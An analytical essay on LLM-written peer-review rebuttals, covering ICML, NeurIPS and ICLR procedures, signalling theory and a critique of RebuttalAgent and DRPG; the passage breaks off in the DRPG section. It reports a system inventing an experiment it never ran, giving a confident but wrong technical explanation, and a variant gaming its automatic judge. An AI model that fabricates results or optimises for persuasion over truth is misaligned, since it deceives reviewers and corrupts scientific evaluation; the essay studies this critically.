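# AI-Written Rebuttals in Peer Review: Persuasion, Grounding and Checks

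## What a rebuttal is and which of its claims can be checked

A rebuttal, which some venues call an author response, is the authors' written reply to the reviews of their paper, sent before the decision to accept or reject it. In machine learning, where conference papers carry more weight than journal articles, the rebuttal is a routine stage of peer review and often the authors' only chance to argue with the people judging their work. Authors can now have a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write some or all of it. How much that matters depends on what a rebuttal can persuade its readers to believe and how much of it they can check.

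### One review cycle

The instructions for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) give dates for each step of the sequence. Authors uploaded anonymous papers by 28 January. Reviewers, many of whom had also submitted papers to the same round, had from 12 February to 12 March to write their reviews and score each paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). ICML aimed to assign five or six papers to each reviewer. The response period opened on 24 March, and authors wrote their rebuttals. A reviewer could then reply once with questions, and the authors could answer once. ICML capped the rebuttal, the reply and the answer at 5,000 characters each, or roughly 800 words. Reviewers had to acknowledge the rebuttal by 3 April, so authors had to write it and reviewers had to first read it within the same ten days.

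After reading the rebuttal, a reviewer can raise, lower or keep the score. In 2026, ICML also began to require a "final justification", in which the reviewer explains whether the rebuttal dealt with the main concerns.

The area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, then reads the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Reviewers and the chair could continue their discussion until 12 April, and the meta-review, the chair's written summary and recommendation, was due on 13 April. ICML tells chairs to rely on the content of the reviews and not just on average scores, and bars them from using generative AI for any part of the job. Authors heard the outcome on 30 April, and those with accepted papers then prepared the camera-ready version, the final text.

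Area chairs can have a lot of rebuttal text to read. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference (Neural Information Processing Systems) had 21,575 submissions and 1,663 area chairs, or about 13 papers per chair. For its next round, NeurIPS (2026) allowed a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters to each review. A chair with 13 papers and three reviews on each could therefore face 390,000 characters of rebuttal, or about 60,000 words, in addition to the papers themselves. In 2026, reviewers and chairs had one week, 3 to 10 August, to confer after the discussion with authors closed. Perhaps because of this workload, the conference also tried an early meta-review. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) explains that the chair now writes a first version before the authors respond and lists the concerns that could change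 the outcome, so that everyone discusses the same few points.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) runs a looser and more public discussion. Authors may revise the paper during the discussion, but reviewers need not look at every revision and may ignore changes that depart too far from the original. For the 2027 conference, authors and reviewers had from 5 to 18 November to talk, and reviewers and chairs have until 16 December to settle the decisions.

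ICLR makes nearly all of its peer review public, so outsiders can see how much discussion takes place. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that in the 2025 round authors joined the discussion of 73% of reviews and reviewers joined in 51%. Reviewers' messages peaked on 25 and 26 November, near the end of a discussion period that opened on 12 November, and about three quarters of scores did not change. A silent reviewer may still have read the rebuttal, but authors can't count on a careful exchange about every point.

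In the following round, ICLR (2026) had 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers when someone scraped and released the identities of authors, reviewers and chairs. The organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttals, froze the discussion and brought in new area chairs. Without revised scores, the new chairs had to infer how each discussion would have ended from what people had already written.

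### Four kinds of claim

Many sentences in a rebuttal make no claim. In *DISAPERE*, Kennard, O'Gorman and colleagues (2021) had computer science graduate students label every sentence in 506 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from ICLR 2019 and 2020. About 37% of the rebuttal sentences were headings, summaries, thanks and other connecting text. Another 48% accepted what the reviewer said or asked, mostly by answering a question, and 16% disputed something. The labelling was hard even for trained annotators, whose agreement on each sentence's function was 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

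Those labels describe how authors respond to a criticism, but a reviewer deciding whether to believe a sentence in the rebuttal needs to know where the evidence for it is.

A claim in a rebuttal is grounded when the submitted paper supports it at a place the reader can find. For example, a reviewer can open the paper and check "Table 4 already reports results on the smaller dataset" in a minute. Claims that rely on a long appendix are harder to check. ICML lets reviewers decide whether to read appendices, so "we prove this in Appendix F" may send a reviewer to twenty pages that nobody on the committee has read, and following a proof takes far longer than finding it.

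New results are much harder to check. If authors write, "We ran the baseline the reviewer asked for, and our method still wins by 2.1 points," a reviewer would need the code, the data, suitable hardware and probably several days to check the claim. NeurIPS lets authors report new results in a rebuttal but forbids attached files and links, except for an anonymised link to code, sent to the area chair, when a reviewer has asked for it. Reviewers can read the new number but can't inspect it, and under the same rules they are supposed to base their recommendation on the original submission. A number that answers their main objection is still hard to forget. ICLR's revised papers help a little because authors can describe the set-up properly, but readers still have to take the experiment on trust.

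Most new results are therefore unverifiable claims, meaning claims that the reviewer cannot check with the material and time available before the decision. They may still be true, and presumably most are honest. A reviewer can, however, check a short proof or counterexample by reading it, if it is written out in full, and can at least see whether a new number is plausible next to the paper's own tables.

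A commitment is a promise to add or change something in the final paper, such as "We will discuss the failure cases in the camera-ready version." It cannot be checked before the decision because the change has not been made yet. Afterwards, anyone can check it for accepted ICML papers by comparing the rebuttal with the final paper, since ICML publishes both along with the original submission. But ICML's instructions say that authors may make the changes reviewers suggested and "are not required to", whereas NeurIPS expects authors to update the paper in light of the discussion. In the sample that Kennard and colleagues labelled, promises made up 2% of rebuttal sentences, while nearly 9% reported that a requested change had already been made.

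The last kind of claim is about the reviewer. The authors may say that the reviewer misread something ("Theorem 2 does not assume independence, as the reviewer believes") or imply that the reviewer doesn't know something ("It is well known in this field that the estimator is unbiased"). The reviewer can check a claimed misreading by rereading the passage, which is nearly as quick as looking up a table if the authors name the passage. With an appeal to common knowledge, there is no passage to reread, so the reviewer has to know the literature or search it. A reviewer who doubts the point also risks looking ignorant by saying so.

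Authors can legitimately claim that a reviewer misunderstood their paper. Reviewers do misread papers, and ICML lists incorrect assumptions and misunderstandings among the things a response can usefully address. Checking these claims is awkward because it falls first to the reviewer accused of the error, who may be defensive or too ready to give way, and then to an area chair with a dozen other papers.

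### Persuasion with and without evidence

Every rebuttal tries to persuade, and conferences want it to, though the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) keeps the scope narrow. Its *New this year* (2026) gives authors one page, without links, mainly to correct factual errors in the reviews and supply details that reviewers asked for. Persuasion is legitimate if a score rises because the authors pointed the reviewer to evidence, and illegitimate if it rises without evidence, for example because the authors sounded certain, flattered the reviewer, or wrote so much that the reviewer agreed to avoid reading the rest. The clearest example of illegitimate persuasion is the evidence-free rebuttal, which confidently contradicts the review without supporting the contradiction.

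This category is wider than misconduct. ICLR holds authors responsible for what they submit and forbids researchers to "deliberately make false or misleading claims". An invented experiment breaks that rule, but a sincere, confident reply with no substance could change a reviewer's score without breaking it.

Courtesy and honest new results are hard to classify this way. ICML advises authors that responses in "professional and polite language are generally the most effective". If so, reviewers already respond to something other than evidence, and LLMs can produce unlimited courtesy. But politeness may just get an annoyed reviewer to look at the evidence, which seems harmless. Evidence for an honest new result exists, but only on the authors' computers, so the reviewer can't distinguish the result from an invented one.

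### Polished, drafted or argued by AI

"AI-written rebuttal" can mean quite different things. In the mildest case, the authors write the reply and an LLM polishes it, correcting the English or cutting it to the character limit. This helps researchers working in a second language, and the facts and argument still come from the people who did the work.

An LLM can also draft the rebuttal under the authors' direction. The authors decide which criticisms to concede and which to contest, and the LLM turns their notes and numbers into prose. The LLM may misstate a claim, for example by describing a slight improvement as a clear one, but the authors know what they meant and can catch the error if they read the draft carefully.

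AI can also plan and argue the rebuttal. It reads the paper and the reviews, chooses how to answer each criticism, looks for support and writes the text, and the authors may do no more than approve it. The system can then contest a criticism that the authors would privately have accepted, promise work they don't intend to do, or report an experiment that nobody ran. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the whole research process, lists analysing reviewers' comments, identifying the evidence needed and drafting responses among the tasks that AI systems now support. These three tasks cover most of what an author does at this stage.

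ICML draws a comparable line for reviewers, based on who supplied the judgment. Its more permissive policy lets them use an LLM to understand a paper and polish a review, but ICML's *LLM Policy* forbids asking one for strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline or the full text. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer has complied. ICLR ran two detectors over all its 2026 reviews and calls the accuracy of such tools "far from perfect", and the finished text alone seems unlikely to reveal whose idea an argument was.

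### From paired datasets to JitsuPeer

Research on rebuttals began with analysis. Around 2020 and 2021, several groups built datasets that paired passages in reviews with the replies to them. Kennard and colleagues built one of these, DISAPERE, to help area chairs cope with the reading, and said they did not recommend generating peer review text. *Exploring Jiu-Jitsu Argumentation for Writing Peer Review Rebuttals* (Purkayastha, Lauscher and Gurevych, 2023) then used DISAPERE's labelled sentences to build a dataset called JitsuPeer. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits this as the first work to set up rebuttal writing explicitly as a task for a machine. Later datasets such as ReviewMT and Re² treated the exchange as a conversation of several turns. By 2026, agent systems (LLMs that work through a task in steps) such as DRPG and Paper2Rebuttal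 were gathering evidence and planning the reply before writing it.

JitsuPeer is based on a theory from the psychology of persuasion. Psychologists had proposed "jiu-jitsu" argument for people who reject science, such as climate-change sceptics. The persuader finds the belief underneath a person's stated reasons and answers in a way that fits it, instead of disputing the reasons themselves. Purkayastha and colleagues treated the aspect of a paper that a reviewer criticised, such as clarity or substance, as the underlying belief, and the section at issue as its theme. They sorted 2,332 critical review sentences into 143 clusters by belief and theme. They then used classifiers to narrow some 6,600 real rebuttal sentences to 1,845 that looked general enough to reuse, and doctoral students compared these in pairs and picked the better rebuttal each time. This produced 302 stock sentences, each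 suited to a type of criticism and to a move such as conceding or rejecting it.

One template, for complaints about clarity, begins "We have significantly improved the writing". Someone could use it without having improved the writing, and the students' comparisons did not test whether the original authors had improved theirs. Stock sentences of this type, which report a task as done, were the most common in the set. Purkayastha and colleagues meant the collection to help junior researchers and non-native speakers, and they insisted that a person should refine the templates for each paper. The models available then could hardly have done this alone, because they picked up the general pattern from about two examples but failed to get beyond the templates they had seen.

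## Theory: what a reviewer should make of claims that cannot be checked

A reviewer who reads "We have significantly improved the writing" has to decide how much of it to believe. An employer reading a cover letter has the same problem, which economists have modelled since the 1970s. Their models fit peer review fairly well, and *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) describes rebuttal in economists' terms, as a game of incomplete information. A paper's authors know whether they ran the experiment, but the reviewer has to rely on what they say.

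### When silence counts against the authors

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asks what a buyer should conclude from what a seller leaves out. Suppose a closed box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and claim on a guarantee. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Any seller with apples to sell therefore does best to state the exact number.

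Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the salesman reports everything that matters.

This works well for grounded claims. Say a reviewer asks whether the authors tuned the baseline. If the paper reports the tuning, the authors can name the page with almost no effort. If they reply that their comparison is "standard in the field", the reviewer should suspect that no such page exists.

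A character limit makes omissions harder to interpret, because authors may skip a point for lack of room. Milgrom covers a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A reviewer who sees three of ten requested experiments should likewise assume the other seven came out no better than the worst of the three.

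None of this holds if nobody can verify the claims. Grossman's example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Any doctor can say that, so a patient learns nothing from it. A new result in a rebuttal is more specific, but before the decision the reviewer can do little more to check it than the patient can to check the doctor's claim.

Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A buyer who can't judge how well a car was built can still see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. Sellers of bad cars would lose money on that promise, so buyers should distrust anyone who offers less than a full warranty. A commitment in a rebuttal can also be checked later, against the camera-ready version, but it doesn't work as a warranty because authors who don't make the promised change lose nothing under ICML's rules.

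### Cheap talk from authors who want acceptance

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much the receiver can learn from such a message. In its model, the sender knows the truth and the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. If the sender wants the receiver to believe something slightly better than the truth, precise reports aren't credible, because the receiver knows the sender would inflate them. The sender can credibly give only a vague report that places the truth within a range. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn.

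*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives an equation for a simple case. Suppose a paper's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, and the authors want the reviewer to rate the paper 0.1 above its true quality. By the equation, the authors can then credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If they want a rating at least 0.25 too high, no message is credible.

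Many authors want their paper accepted whether or not the flaw a reviewer points out is real. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always prefers yes to no, the receiver learns nothing from a simple claim that the answer should be yes. In that case, a reviewer should treat an unsupported "this concern is unfounded" as if the authors had never written it.

That is probably too harsh as a general rule. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally works. Authors and reviewers share some interests, since few researchers want to publish a false theorem under their own names.

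Comparisons can also be credible when praise isn't. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Authors make a similar comparison when they write, "The second concern is right and we can't fix it, but the first rests on a misreading." But this reasoning requires the seller to be indifferent. Authors who know which concern will decide the outcome can concede the other one and look candid. NeurIPS's early meta-review lists the decisive concerns before authors respond, which focuses the discussion but may make concessions less informative.

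Real people don't follow these models closely. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which senders revealed more than theory predicts, while receivers sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes discounted information too heavily. Senders may have been more honest than predicted because people dislike lying. If so, AI drafting could reduce that honesty, because an author who approves a false sentence that an AI wrote may not feel that they are lying.

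### Why effort used to be evidence

Writing a rebuttal takes some time. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how a cost, whether in time or money, can make a message believable. In its example, some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer can't tell which are which but can see how much education each applicant has. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2.

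Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education, while the more productive ones would spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they do. The employer can now tell the groups apart, even though education made nobody more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works. But if education also cost the less productive applicants *y*/2, no threshold would work, because both groups would have the same costs and gains.

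In Spence's account, the time spent producing a signal can help make it credible, so a detailed rebuttal could serve as evidence. Authors who ran an experiment can describe it from their notes, while those who didn't have to invent a set-up and numbers that fit the rest of the paper. Inventing them presumably takes longer and goes wrong more often, though an LLM reduces that difference.

Something like this has already happened in online hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. Before LLMs, making an application one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After LLMs spread, it no longer did. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signal, employers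 hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reviewer is 60% sure a paper has a serious flaw. Out of 100 such papers, 60 have the flaw and 40 don't. Before AI, authors write a convincing reply 90% of the time when there is no flaw and 30% of the time when there is. The reviewer will see 36 convincing replies from sound papers and 18 from flawed ones. Since 18 of these 54 replies defend a real flaw, a convincing reply should lower the reviewer's belief in the flaw from 60% to 33%.

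Now suppose that, with AI, flawed papers also get convincing replies 90% of the time. The reviewer then sees 54 convincing replies for flawed papers and 36 for sound ones. Flawed papers account for 60% of the convincing replies, the same as their share of all the papers, so a convincing reply should not change the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the paper is flawed.

A reviewer who out of habit still lowers their belief in a flaw to 33% after a convincing rebuttal would do better not to read rebuttals at all. Suppose reviewers treat a flaw as real whenever their belief in it is above 50%. If they ignore the rebuttals, they treat all 100 papers as flawed and are wrong about the 40 sound ones. If they read the rebuttals with pre-AI habits, they clear 54 flawed papers and wrongly hold back the 4 sound ones with unconvincing replies, making 58 mistakes. Before AI, the same habits produced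 only 22 mistakes.

A check can restore the lost information. If it catches 80% of the 54 false replies, about 11 get through, alongside the 36 true ones. When a reply passes the check, the reviewer should then lower their belief that the flaw is real to about 23%. This is lower than before AI because the check stops more false replies than bad writing used to.

| Situation | Convincing reply, no flaw | Convincing reply, real flaw | Belief in flaw afterwards |
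|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90% | 30% | 33% |
| AI, no check | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| AI, check on every reply | 90% | 18% uncaught | 23% |
| AI, check on a random half | 90% | 54% uncaught | 47% |

The last row assumes the reviewer doesn't know which replies went through the check. Every row with a check assumes the check never flags a true reply. If the claim is about an experiment that the check can't examine, the reviewer is back at 60%, however well the check works on other claims.

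The example also assumes that nobody's behaviour changes. Vaccari (2026) drops this assumption in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, which models senders who buy AI help to look able and can also supply evidence that AI can't easily imitate, such as a supervised work trial. In that model, more capacity for verification can leave the receiver with less information, because the AI company may respond by switching from strong customers to weak ones. That seems unlikely here, since no AI company sets its prices around one conference's rebuttal rules. Authors are more likely to respond by shifting towards claims that the check can't cover.

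Another of Vaccari's results seems more relevant. When imitation gets easier, strong senders may have to produce more to stand out. This can take more effort than AI saves them, so total welfare can fall even if the receiver still identifies every sender correctly. For rebuttals, authors with sound papers would have to write longer and more elaborate replies to get the credit they used to get for short ones.

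### The case for cheaper rebuttals

So far in the example, AI has helped only authors whose papers are flawed. But some authors have a good answer and write it badly, perhaps because they are working in a second language or have never written a rebuttal. The 90% for sound papers was therefore too high to begin with.

Suppose that before AI, 60% of sound papers and 30% of flawed ones had convincing replies. Among 100 papers, 40 of them sound, reviewers would see 24 convincing replies from sound papers and 18 from flawed ones, so a convincing reply would lower their belief in the flaw from 60% to 43%. If AI raises the rate for sound papers to 90% and leaves the rate for flawed papers at 30%, a convincing reply lowers that belief to 33%. Reviewers then learn more from a convincing reply than they did before AI, and their mistakes fall from 34 to 22 per 100 papers.

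AI can reduce reviewers' mistakes even if it also helps flawed papers. With the same rise from 60% to 90% for sound papers, reviewers make fewer mistakes as long as the figure for flawed papers stays below 50%, and more if it goes above that.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright use a formal model to reach the same conclusion, that access to AI can increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' signals compared with non-experts'. They also ran experiments with job applications and start-up pitches. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the three work, AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. This loss is much smaller than the total collapse in the worked example.

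Help with the writing alone looks better. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) describes a field experiment in which some of nearly half a million jobseekers got software that helped them write their resumes. Employers hired more of the people who got help, and the writing improved most among those who had written worst. If good writing had mattered only as a signal of ability, employers should have ended up with worse workers, but Vaccari, summarizing a later version of the work, reports no evidence that employers were less satisfied. The tool wasn't generative, so although the experiment is a good guide to what happens when an LLM polishes a rebuttal, it is a poor guide to what happens when an LLM supplies the argument.

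An LLM can also help in a way that should worry nobody, by reminding the authors that a table in their own appendix answers the criticism. The reviewer can look at the table, and a claim grounded in this way can be credible even if it took little effort to make.

### Attention, deference and reputation

The basic models assume a reader who draws every inference the evidence allows. A reviewer handling five or six papers may look up one table but probably not thirty. A claim that the reviewer could check but doesn't is no better than cheap talk. A writer could exploit this with a long reply full of precise references, because each reference makes the reply look more trustworthy and leaves the reviewer less time to check the others.

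The example also treats each reviewer as a separate judge, but reviewers read one another's comments. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) found that, at ICLR 2022, scores rose after 28.9% of rebuttals that mentioned another reviewer and 21.0% of those that didn't. Some of that gap may not come from deference, since authors can cite a friendly reviewer only if they have one. But if reviewers do follow each other, one who believes a false reply can influence others, and the area chair may count a single mistake as several independent opinions.

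Reputation could help reviewers judge claims they cannot check. Spence points out that signalling costs stand in for reputation in markets where people appear too rarely to build one. Conference authors come back year after year, but anonymous review hides their record. Employers on Freelancer.com can see workers' records, and Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that they put more weight on past work on the platform as cover letters lost their value. Those records may still be a weak substitute, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as ratings explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

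*Double blind vs. open review* (2020) models a system in which reputation does count. When reviews of accepted papers are public, the community can reward authors who got past a demanding reviewer, and reward reviewers for being demanding. ICLR and ICML already publish rebuttals, and those for accepted papers eventually carry their authors' names. A false claim could therefore in principle hurt its authors later, but this deters them only if someone goes back and checks.

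## Systems that write rebuttals to persuade

In the worked example, AI let authors of flawed papers write convincing replies as often as authors of sound ones. Several research groups published systems in 2026 that aim at something close to this, a convincing answer to whatever a reviewer criticises. One of the most fully documented is RebuttalAgent, which He and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. (The team behind Paper2Rebuttal gave its own, quite different system the same name.)

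### How RebuttalAgent answers a comment

RebuttalAgent answers one criticism at a time. An LLM first splits the review into separate comments, dropping praise and greetings. In a manual check of 100 reviews, He and colleagues judged 98% of the extracted comments accurate.

The system then looks for the relevant parts of the paper. It converts the comment and every paragraph into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and keeps the paragraphs whose vectors are most similar to the comment's. The model that writes the reply sees only those paragraphs, so it can miss a limitation that the authors admit elsewhere. To choose their retrieval method, He and colleagues compared similarity scores, which can't show whether the chosen paragraphs contain the answer.

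In the next step, which sets RebuttalAgent apart, He and colleagues try to give the system a version of "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe and want. From the review alone, the system estimates the reviewer's stance (on a five-step scale from accept to reject), attitude (from enthusiastic to dismissive), main concern and expertise. In one example from the instructions, a reviewer who calls a method incremental and complains about a missing comparison is classed as a sceptical domain expert who will probably reject the paper. The system also sorts each comment by type and severity.

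Using this profile, RebuttalAgent writes a short plan for the comment and then the reply. In another example, a reviewer asked why a planning method should find its goal when rewards are rare, since the learned reward would be flat almost everywhere and give the method no slope to follow. The base model went almost straight to defending the method when it had no profile or plan. Given both, it first granted that the reviewer "raises a valid concern", then explained that the softplus function smooths the reward and lets the method use small slopes that it might otherwise lose.

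The second reply is more tactful and sounds more expert, but its explanation is wrong. The slope of softplus is always between 0 and 1, so passing a reward through it makes every slope smaller and leaves flat regions flat. A reviewer would have to do the calculus to notice the error.

### Training on rewritten rebuttals

RebuttalAgent starts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. He and colleagues took real reviews and rebuttals from the Re² dataset and used GPT-4.1 to split them into more than 200,000 pairs of comments and replies. They removed comments that asked for new experiments and kept about 70,000 of the rest. For each one, a stronger model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 wrote a reviewer profile, a strategy and a new reply. The resulting dataset is RebuttalBench.

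The stronger models could see the authors' real reply while rewriting it, but RebuttalAgent has no such reply to work from. If the real reply includes a detail that isn't in the retrieved paragraphs, the rewritten one may repeat it, which would teach RebuttalAgent to produce such details without a source. Removing requests for experiments should make this rarer, but authors also bring in outside facts when they answer other comments.

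Training has two stages. In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the profile, strategy and reply from the examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes five outputs for each comment, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write like those that scored above the group's average. The fine-tuned model does most of the scoring, so this stage needs no human raters or separate judge.

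### What earns a reward

The score for each output is a weighted sum:

*R* = 0.1 *R*<sub>format</sub> + 0.3 *R*<sub>think</sub> + 0.3 *R*<sub>resp</sub> + 0.3 *R*<sub>div</sub>

- *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has its three labelled parts (analysis, strategy and response) and 0 otherwise. A simple program checks this.
- *R*<sub>think</sub> measures how closely the profile and strategy match those written by the stronger models. The grading instructions penalise contradictions and invented details, but only in the plan.
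- *R*<sub>resp</sub> grades the reply for persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence.
- *R*<sub>div</sub> rewards fresh wording and penalises stock phrases such as "In direct response to this comment".

He and colleagues added *R*<sub>div</sub> because, without it, the model kept using a template of thanks, a numbered list of changes and a closing assurance, which scored well but sounded like a machine. The instructions for *R*<sub>div</sub> tell the grader to score a reply for its style and structure, "not for the technical correctness of its content". Since *R*<sub>div</sub> and *R*<sub>resp</sub> have equal weight, an extra point for wording counts as much as one for substance.

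To show the benefit, He and colleagues compare two versions of the model on one technical question. A reviewer asked whether introducing evidence variables forces an algorithm to restart. The version without *R*<sub>div</sub> answered yes in a stiff numbered list, while the final version answered no in flowing prose. He and colleagues discuss only the writing and prefer the final version, although at most one answer can be right.

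### A judge with no separate score for truth

To compare RebuttalAgent with other systems, He and colleagues trained a separate judge called Rebuttal-RM on more than 100,000 replies. It rates a reply from 0 to 10 on four qualities:

- attitude, meaning tone and professionalism
- clarity, meaning logic, structure and focus
- persuasiveness, meaning the strength of the argument and its evidence
- constructiveness, meaning "commitment to revisions and specific actions taken"

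None of these scores measures truth. Evidence counts towards persuasiveness, but a false claim can still score well if it looks well supported. Rebuttal-RM receives the review and the retrieved paragraphs, not the whole paper, so at best it can detect when a reply contradicts those paragraphs.

Constructiveness is the most worrying of the four because it rewards commitments and reports of finished work, neither of which the judge can check. A rebuttal that honestly says "we have not tested this" presumably scores lower than one that invents a test.

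One reply that He and colleagues showcase as an example of "rigor and openness" appears to report an invented experiment. A reviewer asked how a paper defined its "canonical space", a reference shape used in modelling objects that deform, and whether the choice affected performance. RebuttalAgent replied, "we have conducted additional experiments", and reported that one way of sampling points led to slightly faster convergence. It placed the details in "Section X.Y", a placeholder rather than a real section. RebuttalAgent can't run experiments, and it had no notes from the authors to draw on.

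Some of the judge's training labels also depend on what real reviewers did. He and colleagues treated an author's reply as high quality if the reviewer later raised the score, and then rated it by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the replies that models had written. But a reviewer gives one score to the whole paper, so if one good answer out of ten raised it, the other nine count as good too. A reply that raised the score by making a false claim also counts as good.

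Rebuttal-RM predicts human ratings fairly well. Its agreement with them averaged 0.81 across several measures, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4.1. But the human raters scored the same four qualities as the model, so this agreement is little evidence of whether the replies were accurate.

### The results

The main automatic test used 6,000 comments from Re² that weren't in the training data. Rebuttal-RM gave RebuttalAgent an average score of 9.42, compared with 9.21 for OpenAI's o3 and 7.96 for the untrained base model. On 2,000 comments from more recent ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, RebuttalAgent scored 9.34 and o3 scored 9.09.

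He and colleagues also had three human annotators rate each reply to 100 comments without knowing which system had written it. All three had at least three years of research experience in AI and had reviewed for leading conferences. Their ratings agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79.

| System | Rebuttal-RM | GPT-5 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RebuttalAgent | 9.42 | 7.83 | 9.57 |
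| o3 | 9.21 | 8.64 | 9.26 |
| Base model (Qwen3-8B) | 7.96 | 6.02 | 8.50 |
| Base model trained on real rebuttals | 6.35 | 4.22 | 6.75 |
| RebuttalAgent variant rewarded by Rebuttal-RM | 9.45 | not reported | 8.96 |

RebuttalAgent's lead depends on which model is the judge. With Rebuttal-RM as the judge, it scores about 0.8 points higher on persuasiveness than DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model. With GPT-5 as the judge, o3 scores well above RebuttalAgent, and RebuttalAgent scores no higher than DeepSeek-R1 on persuasiveness. Its remaining lead over DeepSeek-R1 is about one point on constructiveness, which credits promised and reported changes.

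Rebuttal-RM may favour RebuttalAgent because the two have similar origins. Both start from Qwen3-8B, and He and colleagues trained both on GPT-4.1's rewrites, which served as examples of excellence for Rebuttal-RM.

The last row of the table shows most clearly that automatic scores can mislead. He and colleagues trained a variant to maximise Rebuttal-RM's score directly. It apparently learned to write what Rebuttal-RM scores highly, and it got the highest average of any system, 9.45, but human raters gave it 8.96, below o3 and slightly below GPT-4.1.

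Human raters scored RebuttalAgent 0.31 points higher than o3 overall. Its largest advantage was in attitude (9.86 against 9.30), which accounts for nearly half of that lead. On persuasiveness, RebuttalAgent scored 9.34 and o3 scored 9.04.

Neither test included researchers' own replies, so the low score for the model trained on real rebuttals doesn't show that researchers write bad ones. A researcher can cite an experiment from last week or a proof from memory, but a small model that imitates such replies has no such material to draw on, so it may copy their brevity without their content.

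Guessing the reviewer's state of mind may not be what makes RebuttalAgent work. Fine-tuning alone brought the model's score to 8.27, and reinforcement learning raised it to 9.42. Leaving the reviewer profile out of the training data lowered the score to 9.04, but leaving out the "thinking" lowered it only to 9.37.

### Why a high rating may not raise a score

These results don't show that RebuttalAgent would change a real reviewer's score. The annotators read answers to someone else's criticism, while a reviewer has some reason to defend their own and has to explain any change of mind to the area chair. Some reviewers may be easier to persuade than the annotators, because they are tired or want to avoid an argument, but the ratings can't show that either.

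Another difference is that annotators rated one reply to one comment, whereas a reviewer scores a whole paper. A reviewer with six objections can find five of the answers excellent and still reject the paper because of the sixth. That objection might be a request for a new experiment, which RebuttalAgent has not been trained to answer.

The ratings are also close to the top of the scale. People rated even the untrained base model 8.50, so most of these systems already write replies that experienced reviewers call good. Nobody knows how another 0.3 points would affect a decision.

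He et al. found that people and models rate generated rebuttals highly for tone, clarity, apparent strength and willingness to revise. They didn't directly test whether the rebuttals persuade reviewers. A direct test would randomly give the original reviewers either the authors' own rebuttal or a generated one, then record whether they changed their scores.

### DRPG: choosing a line of defence

A second system from January 2026 makes the choice of argument more explicit. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) called it *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, after its four steps, and published the work in July in the Findings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference.

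An LLM first breaks the review into separate points. For each point, the system retrieves the 15 most relevant paragraphs, which cuts the amount of text by about 75%. The planner then chooses a defence, and an LLM writes the reply.

The planner works in a surprising order. An LLM proposes up to five defences for each point without seeing the paper, because Han and colleagues wanted varied ideas. Each defence has to be a "clarification", which says the reviewer got something wrong, or a "justification", which argues that the criticism doesn't undermine the paper even if it is correct. A small neural network then scores how well each retrieved paragraph supports each defence. The planner averages those scores over the 15 paragraphs and converts the averages into probabilities:

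probability of defence *i* = e<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s*<sub>*N*</sub></sup>)

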